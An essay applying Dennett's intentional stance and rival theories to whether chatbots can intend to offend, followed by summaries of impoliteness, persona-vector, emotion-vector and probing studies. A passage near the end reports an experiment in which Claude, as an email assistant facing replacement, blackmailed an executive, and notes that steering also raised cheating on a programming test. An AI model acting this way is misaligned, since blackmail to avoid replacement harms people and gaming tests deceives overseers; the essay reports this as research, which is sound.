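If a chatbot tells an author "You clearly haven't thought about this", one possible explanation is that it wants the author to feel small. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. His theory offers a way to test that explanation without first settling what the program is made of or whether it feels anything.

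### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains them and applies them to chatbots.

From the physical stance, a person treats the thing as a mechanism and uses the laws of physics to predict its next state. From the design stance, the person assumes it will do what it is for. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, the person treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe from what it can perceive, and what it ought to want from its needs, then predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. A thirsty animal that can see a pool will probably walk to it, unless it believes a predator is waiting there.

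The intentional stance is useful against a chess computer. A player can't trace the currents in its circuits during a game, and knowing that engineers designed it to play chess doesn't reveal whether it will move a knight or a rook. The player can still guess that it wants to capture a bishop, or thinks it should bring its queen out early. These guesses may be wrong, but the player has no better method during the game.

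The same method works on a chatbot's answers. Frankish asked ChatGPT about the novelist Honoré de Balzac, and it replied that he had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Its other answers were that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. Anyone who credited the chatbot with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted the gist of all these answers, though not the wording. The method has limits, since in another trial ChatGPT placed the wedding in Paris.

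Dennett added a rule of parsimony, under which people should take the intentional stance only when it predicts what they could not feasibly predict from the other stances, and should attribute no more specific beliefs and desires than the predictions need. Attributing contempt for an author to a chatbot is therefore justified only if it predicts something that a simpler explanation does not.

### Useful fiction or real intentions

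Philosophers draw different conclusions from successful predictions of this kind. One is that a chatbot's beliefs and desires are a useful fiction. Readers can predict what a character in a novel will do without thinking that the character has a mind. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) develops a view of this kind. On such a view, "it wants to belittle me" could help a user predict the chatbot's next reply very accurately and still be false, so the chatbot would never really intend to offend.

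The other conclusion, interpretationism, is that having an intention is just behaving in ways that fit the attribution well enough. Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, if the best way to predict the chatbot's behaviour were to assume that it wished to belittle someone, the wish would be real, even if there is only arithmetic inside.

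Dennett thought the intentional stance picks out "real patterns" in behaviour, which someone who knew only the physics would miss, so he denied that beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder. Roughly, a pattern is real if it lets people describe or predict events more briefly than by listing every detail, and it can exist before anyone notices it. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, contrasts this with Jerry Fodor's stronger realism, which holds that beliefs and desires are particular structures inside the head that cause behaviour. Frankish calls Dennett's kind of theory shallow and Fodor's deep. On a deep theory, a chatbot could behave exactly like someone who wants to belittle an author, yet lack the wish because nothing inside it plays the right causal role.

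*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) presents an interpretationist case that language models have intentions. In one of its examples, a model introduces a new name for part of a diagram. If we suppose that the model intends the name to apply to that part, we can explain what it wrote and predict how it would answer further questions more efficiently than we could from the details of its programming. For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence that the model has the intention, by the same standard under which people have intentions and apples do not.

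An intention to use a name in a certain way is very different from an intention to hurt someone, though, and a model could have the first without the second. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a program built on a language model that has a larger goal, holding a Valentine's Day party, and spends its day in conversations about it. Without that goal, little would unify those conversations, whereas a single curt sentence about a draft leaves much less for a goal to unify.

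David Chalmers proposes a vocabulary for people who don't want to choose between these views. His 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be suitably interpreted as showing that desire, whether or not the desire is real. In another 2025 paper, which Millière and Buckner discuss, Chalmers proposes that researchers look inside models for "generalized" versions of belief and desire that need not share every feature of the human ones. With this vocabulary, people can ask whether a chatbot had a quasi-intention to offend without first agreeing whether a quasi-intention is an intention.

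### Two explanations of one remark

The author who receives the remark about the draft might conclude, "It wants to belittle me." Someone else might say the chatbot is only continuing the tone of the conversation. This second explanation mostly takes the design stance, since developers train chatbots to write replies that fit the conversation so far. But predicting what fits a message requires understanding what the message means. As *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* observes, people often have to mix the intentional and design stances.

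The explanations compete because they predict different behaviour when circumstances change. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A system that wants to belittle someone should therefore try another method when the first fails.

| What the author does next | If it wants to belittle the author | If it continues the tone |
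|---|---|---|
| Asks "What's wrong with it?" | It picks the criticisms most likely to hurt. | It is curt, but may be useful. |
| Apologises for rushing and asks for help | It exploits the apology, or stops because it has won. | It softens. |
| Starts a new conversation with a politer request | It finds another way to belittle the author. | It is polite. |
| Replies that the remark was hilarious | It tries something more hurtful. | It joins in the joke. |

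The tone of the next reply is a poor test, because both explanations predict more curtness. The content may be a better one. If the draft has a good section on costs and the chatbot curtly praises it, a wish to belittle is less plausible.

The apology is a better test, but the supposed wish doesn't by itself predict how the chatbot will respond to one. Some bullies press their advantage, and others are satisfied when the victim gives in. Beliefs and desires predict behaviour only in combination, and anyone who can add another desire whenever a prediction fails will never have to give up the theory. If the chatbot becomes friendly, a defender of the malicious explanation can say that it wanted an apology and got one. That is possible, but the duller explanation already predicted the friendliness without the extra desire.

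The chatbot might also reply, "I'm sorry, I was being cruel," but this would be weak evidence of cruelty. Shevlin points out that human writing often refers to inner states, so a model trained on it can be expected to write such sentences whether or not they are true of it. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine business in its offices, the model wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it has no body.

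Rewording the request mainly tests whether the model has a lasting wish to hurt people. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the researcher Murray Shanahan and others have noted that small changes to a question can make a model behave very differently. If the hostility disappears when the author writes "please comment" instead of "be brutal", it probably came from the request. But Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent, in which case the second agent's politeness would reveal little about what the first one wanted.

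The author could test the first agent without starting a new conversation, because many chatbots let a user return to an earlier point and send a different message. The author could try the apology, the joke and an unrelated question several times each, all from the same point. An engineer could also delete the rude sentence from the history before asking for the next reply. A colleague would still be resentful if an email were lost, but a chatbot's hostility probably wouldn't survive the deletion unless something else in the conversation, or in notes the service had stored, supported it.

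A chatbot's rude remark is not always best explained as a continuation of the conversation's tone. If the conversation had been friendly until then, an instruction or an unlucky random draw would be a more likely cause. Suppose the company running the service had secretly told the chatbot to discourage applicants. It might be blunt with one applicant, warn another about competition and give a third needless paperwork. Assuming that it wants to discourage applicants would then predict its behaviour better than the tone of the conversation would. The intent would originally be the company's, but the chatbot would be choosing how to carry it out with each applicant.

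### The chat game

Frankish offers another explanation, in which chatbots have a great many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what Frankish calls the chat game. The game's only player receives messages and tries to produce replies that count as cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for verse. The remark about the draft would then be a move that seemed to suit the author's request, made with no wish to tell the author anything or hurt anyone.

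Frankish reaches this view by following Dennett's instruction to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People depend on one another's cooperation, so it makes sense for them to want to inform, warn or persuade. A language model has no such needs and would gain nothing by belittling an author.

This argument relies too heavily on needs. A chess computer has no needs either, but its opponent predicts its moves by assuming that it tries to win. Frankish attributes to it only a desire to play chess, but "playing" must then include trying to win, because a machine that aimed only to make legal moves would play quite differently. Training can apparently give a system a goal that serves no need of its own, and the argument doesn't show that such a goal could never be hurtful.

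Parsimony is a better reason to accept the chat game explanation. Frankish concedes that if people did nothing but talk, it might be enough to say that they were playing the chat game too. But a person's talk is part of a much wider pattern of behaviour. The spiteful colleague who writes an unkind email may also leave the author's name off the slides, and spite explains both. The chatbots Frankish had in mind only produced text, while current AI agents can also send emails and edit files. If an agent insulted the author and then, without any instruction, moved the proposal to the bottom of the pile, the chat game would no longer explain everything it did.

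### What researchers have found inside models

Deep theories require more than a pattern of behaviour, so the model's internal states matter. Internal representations are states that carry information about something and help determine what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of them comes from a 2023 study by Li and colleagues involving the board game Othello.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, or about one square per board.

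A probe might find information that the model contains but never uses. To rule this out, the researchers altered the model's internal numbers so that they represented a different piece on a square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The researchers also left games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves out of the model's training. The model did equally well on those games, so it hadn't simply memorised the games it was trained on.

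The findings don't show that the model intended to win. Later research suggests that it tracked the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that it played out possible moves to find a way to win. Similarly, a chatbot might represent a sentence as insulting without aiming to insult.

Larger models show some evidence of planning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model activates possible rhyming words before it writes the line that will end with one of them. It settles on something like a goal and then writes towards it, which is a very small plan in Bratman's sense. AI agents that write software provide more substantial examples. They divide a task into parts, test their work and revise their plans when something fails, and an interpretationist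 can naturally describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

Goldstein and Levinstein still see reasons for caution:

- **Borrowed goals:** an agent's objectives come from the user's instructions.
- **Short memory:** without stored notes, each session begins from nothing.
- **Mixed influences:** training, the operator's instructions and the user's request all shape what the agent does, and may not add up to one coherent set of goals.

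Borrowed goals seem the least serious problem, since a hired killer takes the goal from a client and still intends to kill. The lack of coherence is more serious, because attributing a desire to a system predicts its behaviour only if the system pursues that desire with some consistency. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is an open question whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to have desires and intentions.

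They also consider that the instability may be only apparent. A model might have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and write whatever seems likely to achieve it in each conversation. If so, a rude remark would usually be a failed attempt to please, or a successful one when the user had asked for harsh criticism, and the model's stable desires would be evidence against an intent to offend.

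Goldstein and Levinstein expect deep theories to become easier to apply as research into models' internal states improves, but for now that research can mislead. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had probably learned some superficial feature that often accompanies truth. A probe for an intention to offend could similarly detect harsh wording instead of the intention.

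### Thermostats and a machine that looks up its answers

The intentional stance also works on a thermostat, which "wants" to keep a room at 20 degrees and turns the heating on when it "believes" the room is colder. Critics take this to show that the stance applies too widely to reveal anything about minds. Dennett accepted that a thermostat is a very simple intentional system, but he held that it can't distinguish rooms or boilers from anything else, so at most it believes that something is too something. An observer can predict its behaviour just as well by treating it as a device designed to control heating.

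Likewise, people can attribute a wish to belittle to a chatbot only if its behaviour distinguishes belittling from being frank, joking or following an instruction. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* recommends the stance as the best available tool for explaining language models. A reader commented on the essay that there is really one intentional stance for thermostats and another for people, and that the two lead to different predictions. Saying that a chatbot "wants" something therefore tells us little until we know how closely its wanting resembles ours. Shevlin similarly suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how widely the system uses it.

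Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment is a more serious challenge to interpretationism. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It understands nothing and only looks up the right entry, but it talks as well as a person. If it printed "You clearly haven't thought about this", the reader could interpret the remark as easily as if a colleague had written it, yet it is hard to believe that the machine would intend anything by it, though whoever wrote the entry might have.

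Language models are not machines of this kind. Millière and Buckner note that these models memorise some passages but also produce text that was not in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount. A full table would also be impossibly large, since even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of twenty words.

This reply answers the comparison for language models, but it doesn't answer the objection to the theory, which is supposed to hold for any system. An interpretationist can either accept that Block's machine would have intentions or add that the behaviour must come from the right kind of process. The second option is more believable. Because the theory would then no longer depend on behaviour alone, evidence such as the Othello study would become relevant to whether a chatbot has intentions.

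### Whether anything means something to the model

John Searle distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of a person's thoughts from the "as-if" intentionality in remarks such as "my lawn is thirsty". The lawn behaves somewhat as if it wanted water, but it has no state that is about water. Searle also recognised derived intentionality, which sentences and maps have because people use them to represent things. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) illustrates this with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake about the weather, because the number means nothing to it. By this standard, "it wants to belittle me", said of a language model, might be no more literal than "my lawn is thirsty".

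Dennett answered that nobody can draw a principled line between systems that really have beliefs and those that people merely find it convenient to treat as having them. Another reply draws on theories that selection gives a state its content. Goldstein and Levinstein mention toads, whose brains respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads that responded this way caught more flies. Training also selects a model's internal states for what they contribute, so those states might acquire content in a similar way.

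Neither reply would satisfy Searle, who thought that genuine intentionality requires consciousness. If he was right, two people could agree on everything a chatbot will do and every number inside it, and still disagree about whether it intends to offend. The tests with apologies and reworded prompts could not settle the question.

Building on this distinction, Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard actions as one's own. Keshet holds that language models lack both, so they cannot be responsible for what they write. The title refers to the random draw that selects each token. Because of this draw, the same prompt may produce a friendly reply on one run and a harsh one on the next. Keshet argues that this randomness makes an output unpredictable but does not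 make anyone its author, even though the variation can look like a choice between alternatives.

That objection is correct, but it establishes less than the title suggests. The draw selects from probabilities the model has calculated, and those calculations might involve something like choosing even if the draw does not. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between two insults may still intend to insult.

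The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot treat their outputs as their own. Keshet supports this premise partly by describing training as next-token prediction, which overlooks post-training. Post-training rewards whole answers and so selects for what they achieve, though this doesn't prove that the model commits itself to anything.

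Keshet also replies to Dennett that the intentional stance is a tool for prediction and doesn't establish that beliefs mean anything to the system. An interpretationist would say this assumes the point in dispute, that having beliefs takes more than the right pattern of behaviour. But sampling does matter when someone judges a single remark. A harsh reply that appears once in fifty runs is poor evidence of a settled aim, and an author who sees only that reply can't know how unusual it was.

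### Role play and the missing actor

Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating a chatbot as playing a role. People can then use words such as "believes" and "wants" to understand the character without attributing a mind to the machine. A remark that belittles an author would show what sort of character the chatbot was playing, much as a villain's speech does in a play.

Shevlin objects that role play normally involves an actor. When an actor plays an angry man, the anger isn't real, but the actor does intend to portray anger, and that intention explains the performance. If a chatbot is playing a role with nobody behind it, something else must explain why its behaviour is coherent. Shevlin acknowledges that Shanahan and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and cites an unpublished manuscript on it by Goldstein and Lederman.

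A defender can answer that the training text supplies the coherence. Shevlin compares this with the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result may make sense even though nobody planned it. The comparison suits base models, which drift between voices, but is less convincing for a chatbot that keeps up one character while searching the web, taking in new information and cooperating with other programs. Shevlin thinks explaining such behaviour may require at least minimal beliefs, desires and intentions in the system itself.

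Even if Shevlin is right, the actor's intentions need not match the character's, just as a novelist need not share a character's spite. A chatbot could really intend to produce a suitable reply while the contempt belonged only to the character. Frankish's chat game fits this quite well.

### What would hold the intention

The author who says "it wants to belittle me" may not have a particular thing in mind. Frankish rules out the abstract model, such as GPT-4 as a design, because abstract things cannot cause anything. He assumes the agent is a copy running on a server, but allows that each chat session might be a separate agent. Chalmers argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* reports his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. The cart depends on machines around the world, but the customer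 has one cart with particular things in it. Similarly, different servers could compute successive replies in a single conversation.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and neglects phenomenology, which concerns experience. But the mechanics are a sensible place to start when the question is about intent to offend, because anything that intends to offend someone must have some information about that person.

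The trained network is a poor candidate by this test. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, producing praise for one author and criticism of another, and they normally contain no record of the author who has just submitted a draft. They could contain a general tendency to be cruel, but not an aim directed at this author. The conversation is another candidate, and it does contain the draft and everything the author has said about it. A commenter on pauldfr's newsletter defends this option, arguing that much talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires to assign to the whole model. The commenter assigns them instead to individual agents, roughly one for each conversation.

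The remaining candidate for having the intention is the persona, which can end while the conversation continues. Suppose the author asks the chatbot to play a sneering critic for ten minutes and then asks it for a soup recipe. The wish to belittle should end with the role if it belonged only to the critic, but if it belonged to the conversation, it might persist and lead to a belittling remark about the author's cooking.

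## What models do, and what happens inside them, when they write rudely

A user who asks a chatbot to play a sneering critic has asked for rudeness. Something similar happened in an experiment that made headlines in April 2026. Jonathan Culpeper and Vittorio Tantucci, another linguist at Lancaster University, had ChatGPT write lines for people quarrelling over parking spaces, and some of the lines were insults and threats. Other researchers have looked inside different models for patterns of activity that go with rudeness, anger, and what a user wants from a reply.

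### Five quarrels over parking

Tantucci and Culpeper argued in 2021 that people feel pressure to match the politeness or impoliteness they receive, so an insult creates an imbalance that a counter-insult corrects. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* they later tested whether ChatGPT's text follows the same pattern.

The researchers used five real disputes that someone at the scene had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each step, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything the people had said so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. They then added the next turn from the real dispute and asked again. ChatGPT occasionally asked them to confirm that the material was for academic work and would not cause harm.

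Tantucci and Culpeper scored every turn to compare the model's lines with the real ones. A turn gets two points for a conventional formula for giving offence, one for each impolite word, and one more for aiming the remark at the listener with "you".

| Wording | Formula | Impolite words | "You" | Score before length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| "fucking idiot" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
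| "you fucking idiot" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

They then adjusted the scores for length, raising them for long turns and lowering them for short ones. A bare "No" scored −1.3. A passer-by's long turn telling a driver that her mouth was disgusting and she ought to be ashamed scored 9.5. The score reflects wording and effort, and Tantucci and Culpeper stress that it does not measure how impolite anyone found the turn. It also excludes implied impoliteness, such as sarcasm, which they counted separately.

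The people were ruder by this measure. Their turns averaged about 1.6 points and ChatGPT's about 1.0. The estimated difference was 0.53, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.08 to 0.97, so the true difference probably lies in that range if the statistical model is right. Much of the gap came from vocabulary. People used about four impolite words in every ten turns, and ChatGPT used about one.

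ChatGPT used implication in 27 per cent of its turns, compared with 9 per cent of the human ones. In one dispute, a driver threatened to splatter another man's glasses all over his face, and the second man swore at him. At the same point, ChatGPT wrote, "Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

The model's lines also became ruder as the disputes went on, by an estimated 0.08 points per turn, or about one point every dozen turns. The body of the accepted manuscript gives the interval as 0.1 to 0.14, which would exclude the estimate. The appendix table gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the 0.1 looks like a misplaced digit. At the bottom of the corrected range, the model would take a hundred turns to become one point ruder. The later lines included "you speccy little gobshite" and "I swear I'll key your fucking car".

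### What the quarrels can show

In the experiment, ChatGPT 4.0 wrote personal abuse and threats when researchers asked it to continue an abusive scene, despite training meant to prevent such output. A company might wrongly assume that the training had removed this ability.

It is much weaker evidence about how ChatGPT treats its users. Nobody in the car parks had insulted ChatGPT, which was asked what a particular angry person would plausibly say next. A courteous novelist could answer the same request with a threat to key a car. ChatGPT's predictions were usually more polite than what the real people said, but not always. One woman entered a dispute by saying "Excuse me" and asking a man to move, whereas ChatGPT had her say "Jesus, get a grip".

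The rise over time may have occurred because the human quarrels also tended to escalate, so ChatGPT's later lines had to fit a more hostile scene. For example, the driver had already threatened the man's glasses by the time ChatGPT wrote "speccy", an insult for someone who wears glasses. To test whether the length of a quarrel has its own effect, researchers could put the same final insult after two turns of argument and after twenty. They could also run a long dispute in which everyone stays civil. Without such comparisons, they can't tell whether ChatGPT became more ready to insult as the quarrel went on or was just as able to match the scene throughout.

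By the procedure Tantucci and Culpeper describe, each line from ChatGPT answered a turn from the recording, although they set out several of the later lines one after another, which makes them read like a quarrel ChatGPT is having with itself. They suggest that ChatGPT used sarcasm to dampen conflict, but none of the people in the dispute heard the sarcastic lines, so the lines could not have calmed anyone or made matters worse. Sarcasm can also offend as much as open abuse, so the model's lower score may understate how offensive its lines were.

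Another finding was that ChatGPT matched the impoliteness of the preceding turn about as closely as people did. The estimated difference was 0.10, but the interval, from −0.44 to 0.65, includes both zero and a difference as large as the gap in overall rudeness, so we can't conclude that the model and the people behaved alike.

Tantucci and Culpeper explain their results as an "AI moral dilemma": developers want a chatbot to behave both morally and like a human being, but human beings retaliate. Tantucci and Culpeper doubt that anyone can resolve this conflict. In their experiment, however, the demand for human-like retaliation came largely from the prompt. Someone who swears at a chatbot because it got a recipe wrong hasn't asked it to write a furious driver's lines. Tantucci and Culpeper also cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT 4.0 was less engaged when answering deliberately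 impolite prompts than polite ones, but wasn't clearly impolite.

Two outside linguists, Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre, made similar points to the press. They had published their own paper on whether ChatGPT can recognise impoliteness, according to Uppsala University's *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?* In Ta Nea's *Λίγα με το ChatGPT γιατί ξέρει ποιος είσαι και πού... μένεις* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, Andersson calls the study one of the most interesting on AI and language, but adds that it doesn't show that ChatGPT will turn rude merely because a user is aggressive. McIntyre doubts that ChatGPT would have produced such language outside the study's tightly defined conditions.

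The version matters too. ChatGPT had already reached version 5 when Tantucci and Culpeper wrote up their work on 4.0. With other and newer models, researchers often study something different. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), for example, scores the quality of answers that GPT, Gemini and Claude models give to polite and impolite prompts in several languages. Those scores can show whether rude users get worse help, but a low-scoring answer isn't necessarily rude.

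### From "not to attribute agency" to "seek revenge"

Tantucci and Culpeper explain early in their paper that they will sometimes write as if ChatGPT were a person, saying for instance that it "expresses impoliteness". They do this "not to attribute agency to the system" but because users often treat its output as if it came from someone. Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, opens with the claim that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". It also quotes the study as describing an ability to make people accountable "and/or desire a payback". The corresponding sentence in the accepted manuscript has "enact forms of accountability" and doesn't mention desire. A later article on the student news site The Tab, *'I'll key your car'* (2026), says AI could learn to seek revenge "just like humans".

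Both "learn" and "revenge" are misleading here. The experiment did not train ChatGPT, so its weights stayed the same throughout, and only the text it was given changed. Revenge is something a person takes for a wrong done to them or to someone they care about. If anyone wanted revenge in the fifth turn of a dispute, it was the man whose glasses the driver had threatened, not ChatGPT.

This way of talking was already in the manuscript, which has a section headed "What AI 'thought' turn after turn" and describes ChatGPT as learning from retaliation and using sarcasm to avoid escalation. A disclaimer near the beginning does little to stop readers from taking such sentences literally, particularly when the sentences are more memorable than the disclaimer.

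### A direction for rudeness

Tantucci and Culpeper could see only what ChatGPT wrote. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for a *direction*, a pattern in which some numbers go up and others go down when the model's text has a certain trait. They can then add that pattern to the numbers while the model writes and see what changes. They call this steering.

Chen and others, who found the "evil" pattern in 2025, call such directions persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted their method to study four traits, one of which they called "impolite" and defined as responding in a rude or hostile tone. The method has four steps:

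1. Researchers describe a character who has the trait and one who has the opposite trait, and get the model to write responses for each. Moskvoretskii and colleagues collected 100 responses per trait.
2. A second model scores every response for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fail on either.
3. At one layer of the model, they average the internal numbers over the remaining responses of each kind.
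4. They subtract one average from the other:

v = h(impolite) − h(polite)

Suppose that a layer had only three numbers, and that they averaged 2, 3 and 4 in impolite text and 2, 5 and 1 in polite text. The vector would be 0, −2 and 3. (Real layers have thousands of numbers, and these are invented.) To steer the model, researchers add a scaled copy of the vector at each step of writing:

new h = h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

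Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and c sets the strength. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried this on neutral prompts that they had not used to find the vector, the responses became more impolite.

The experiments mainly used OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have released copies from many points during training. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, and vectors from this early stage still affected the finished chatbot. The post-training stage that used sample conversations weakened the effect of the impolite vector, probably because the sample answers were courteous. The "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors weakened only later, when developers trained the model on preferred and rejected answers.

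This supports the view that post-training makes rudeness less likely without removing the capacity for it, but it doesn't show that the model ever aims to offend. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call impoliteness a "stylistic violation", and their method finds whatever distinguishes rude-sounding text from polite text. Spiteful and thoughtless remarks could both count as rude. Some measures of politeness explicitly exclude intent. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), for example, instructs an automatic grader to judge how a request would sound to a typical recipient, "not the writer's intent", so researchers who use labels of this kind find a direction for tone.

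Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the impolite and evil vectors changed in parallel during training, and they suspect that the two are intertwined. Their evil character, unlike the impolite one, actively wants to harm or manipulate people. The model may therefore associate a rude tone with malice, much as readers do. But that association would not mean that the model aims to hurt the person reading its reply.

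### Anger, calm and harsh replies

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotions instead of character traits. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character feeling that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average across the stories for all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The pattern that remained for "angry" made words such as "rage", "fury" and "fucking" more likely.

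These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was dangerous, even though only one digit in the message had changed. The same "angry" vector responds to an angry user, an angry character in a story and an angry reply from Claude. A vector's activity is therefore primarily evidence that the model has recognised a concept. It doesn't show whose emotion it is or whether anyone feels it. Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything.

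The vectors nevertheless affect what Claude writes. Sofroniew and colleagues scored the harshness (unnecessary criticism or negativity) of Claude's replies to users with unlikely beliefs. Strengthening the "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" vector made the replies harsher, as did weakening "happy", "loving" or "calm". One user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Claude normally disagreed politely, suggested a way to test the belief and advised talking to someone about the anxiety. With "calm" strongly suppressed, it opened with "I think you're fucking terrified" and told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist at once.

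That reply is rude by most people's standards, but it is hard to read as an attempt to hurt. Both versions disputed the belief and urged the user to seek help. The second sounded more alarmed and was much less tactful, and its rudeness resembles Goffman's incidental offences. A change inside the model made the reply harsher, with no sign of a new aim to offend.

In another test, the same kind of change altered the model's actions as well as its tone. Claude played a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Moderately strengthening "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and strengthening "calm" by the same amount lowered it to zero. When steered strongly towards "angry", the assistant wrote "Let him BURN" and told the whole company about the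 affair, giving up its leverage over him.

If a person did that, we would say they wanted to hurt him, and an interpretationist has some reason to say the same of the assistant. It picked a victim, used what it knew about him and gave up its own advantage to harm him. The evidence comes from an artificial scenario and an early version of the model, and the researchers had added the anger themselves. Still, it shows that such states can contribute to behaviour that looks aimed at someone. The particular goal must come from the situation, because the "desperate" vector also made Claude more likely to cheat on a programming test, where there was nobody to blackmail.

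The "angry" vector can also be active when the reply is civil. A user asked Claude for help getting young, low-income players with "high-spending behavior" to spend more time on a mobile game. The vector was active while Claude listed the harms in its reasoning, less active during the refusal, and much less active when Claude asked whether it could help with something else. The reply showed little hostility, though a user who could see the vector might conclude that Claude was hostile.

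A grudge would require a more lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is currently reading or writing. They also looked for a signal that would track a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the speaker changed the subject. Their best candidate worked on conversations like those it was trained on but gave messy results on ordinary text. They acknowledge that such a state might exist in a form their method would miss, and the model can always look back at earlier parts of the conversation. But they found nothing resembling the resentment building up during an argument that talk of revenge suggests.

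There is also a little evidence about how this newer model responds when it is the target of rudeness. One test message complained that Claude's last response was "completely unhelpful" and had wasted the user's time. Claude's reply began, "I appreciate you being direct with me." In this and seven other test conversations, the "loving" vector became more active just before Claude's reply. Activity at that point had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional tone of the words that followed, so the tone is partly settled before the first word. Post-training had also lowered the activity of "spiteful", along with that of cheerful emotions such as "playful" and "enthusiastic". One mild complaint can't establish how Claude would respond to an hour of abuse, but it is closer to ordinary use than playing a part in someone else's quarrel.

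### Recognising what a user wants

People can be rude by ignoring what someone obviously wants from them. If a man shows a friend his first birdhouse and says he is proud of it, the friend may hurt him by listing improvements. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether language models represent the difference between users who want recognition and users who want criticism.

Kwon wrote pairs of messages with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one version the sender began by saying they were proud of their work, and in the other they began by asking for bluntness. Kwon recorded the model's internal state just before it would reply and trained a probe, like those in the Othello study, to tell the two kinds of message apart.

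Kwon tested the probe on phrasings that were not in its training data, to check that it had not just learned to associate words such as "blunt" with criticism. A classifier that only counted words got 48 per cent right, no better than chance. In the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe got 74 per cent right at an early layer and 100 per cent at a later one. It also got 100 per cent at its best layer in five other open models. When the sender stated no preference and mentioned only that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probe was still right 87 to 95 per cent of the time. The word-counting classifier also did better on these messages, with 65 per cent right.

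The models did not always act on this information. Qwen2.5-3B left out unrequested feedback in only 65 per cent of its replies to people who wanted recognition. When Kwon added a direction closely related to the probe's, the figure rose to 98 per cent. Two of the other models showed a similar gap, while three already gave suitable replies most of the time. A plain instruction worked nearly as well as steering, but a vague one, to consider what the person was looking for, lowered the figure to 45 per cent.

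The probe in this study shows that the model represents the user's intent, which is not direct evidence of whether the model has any intent of its own. Someone who reads only that researchers have "decoded intent" from a language model could easily miss the difference.

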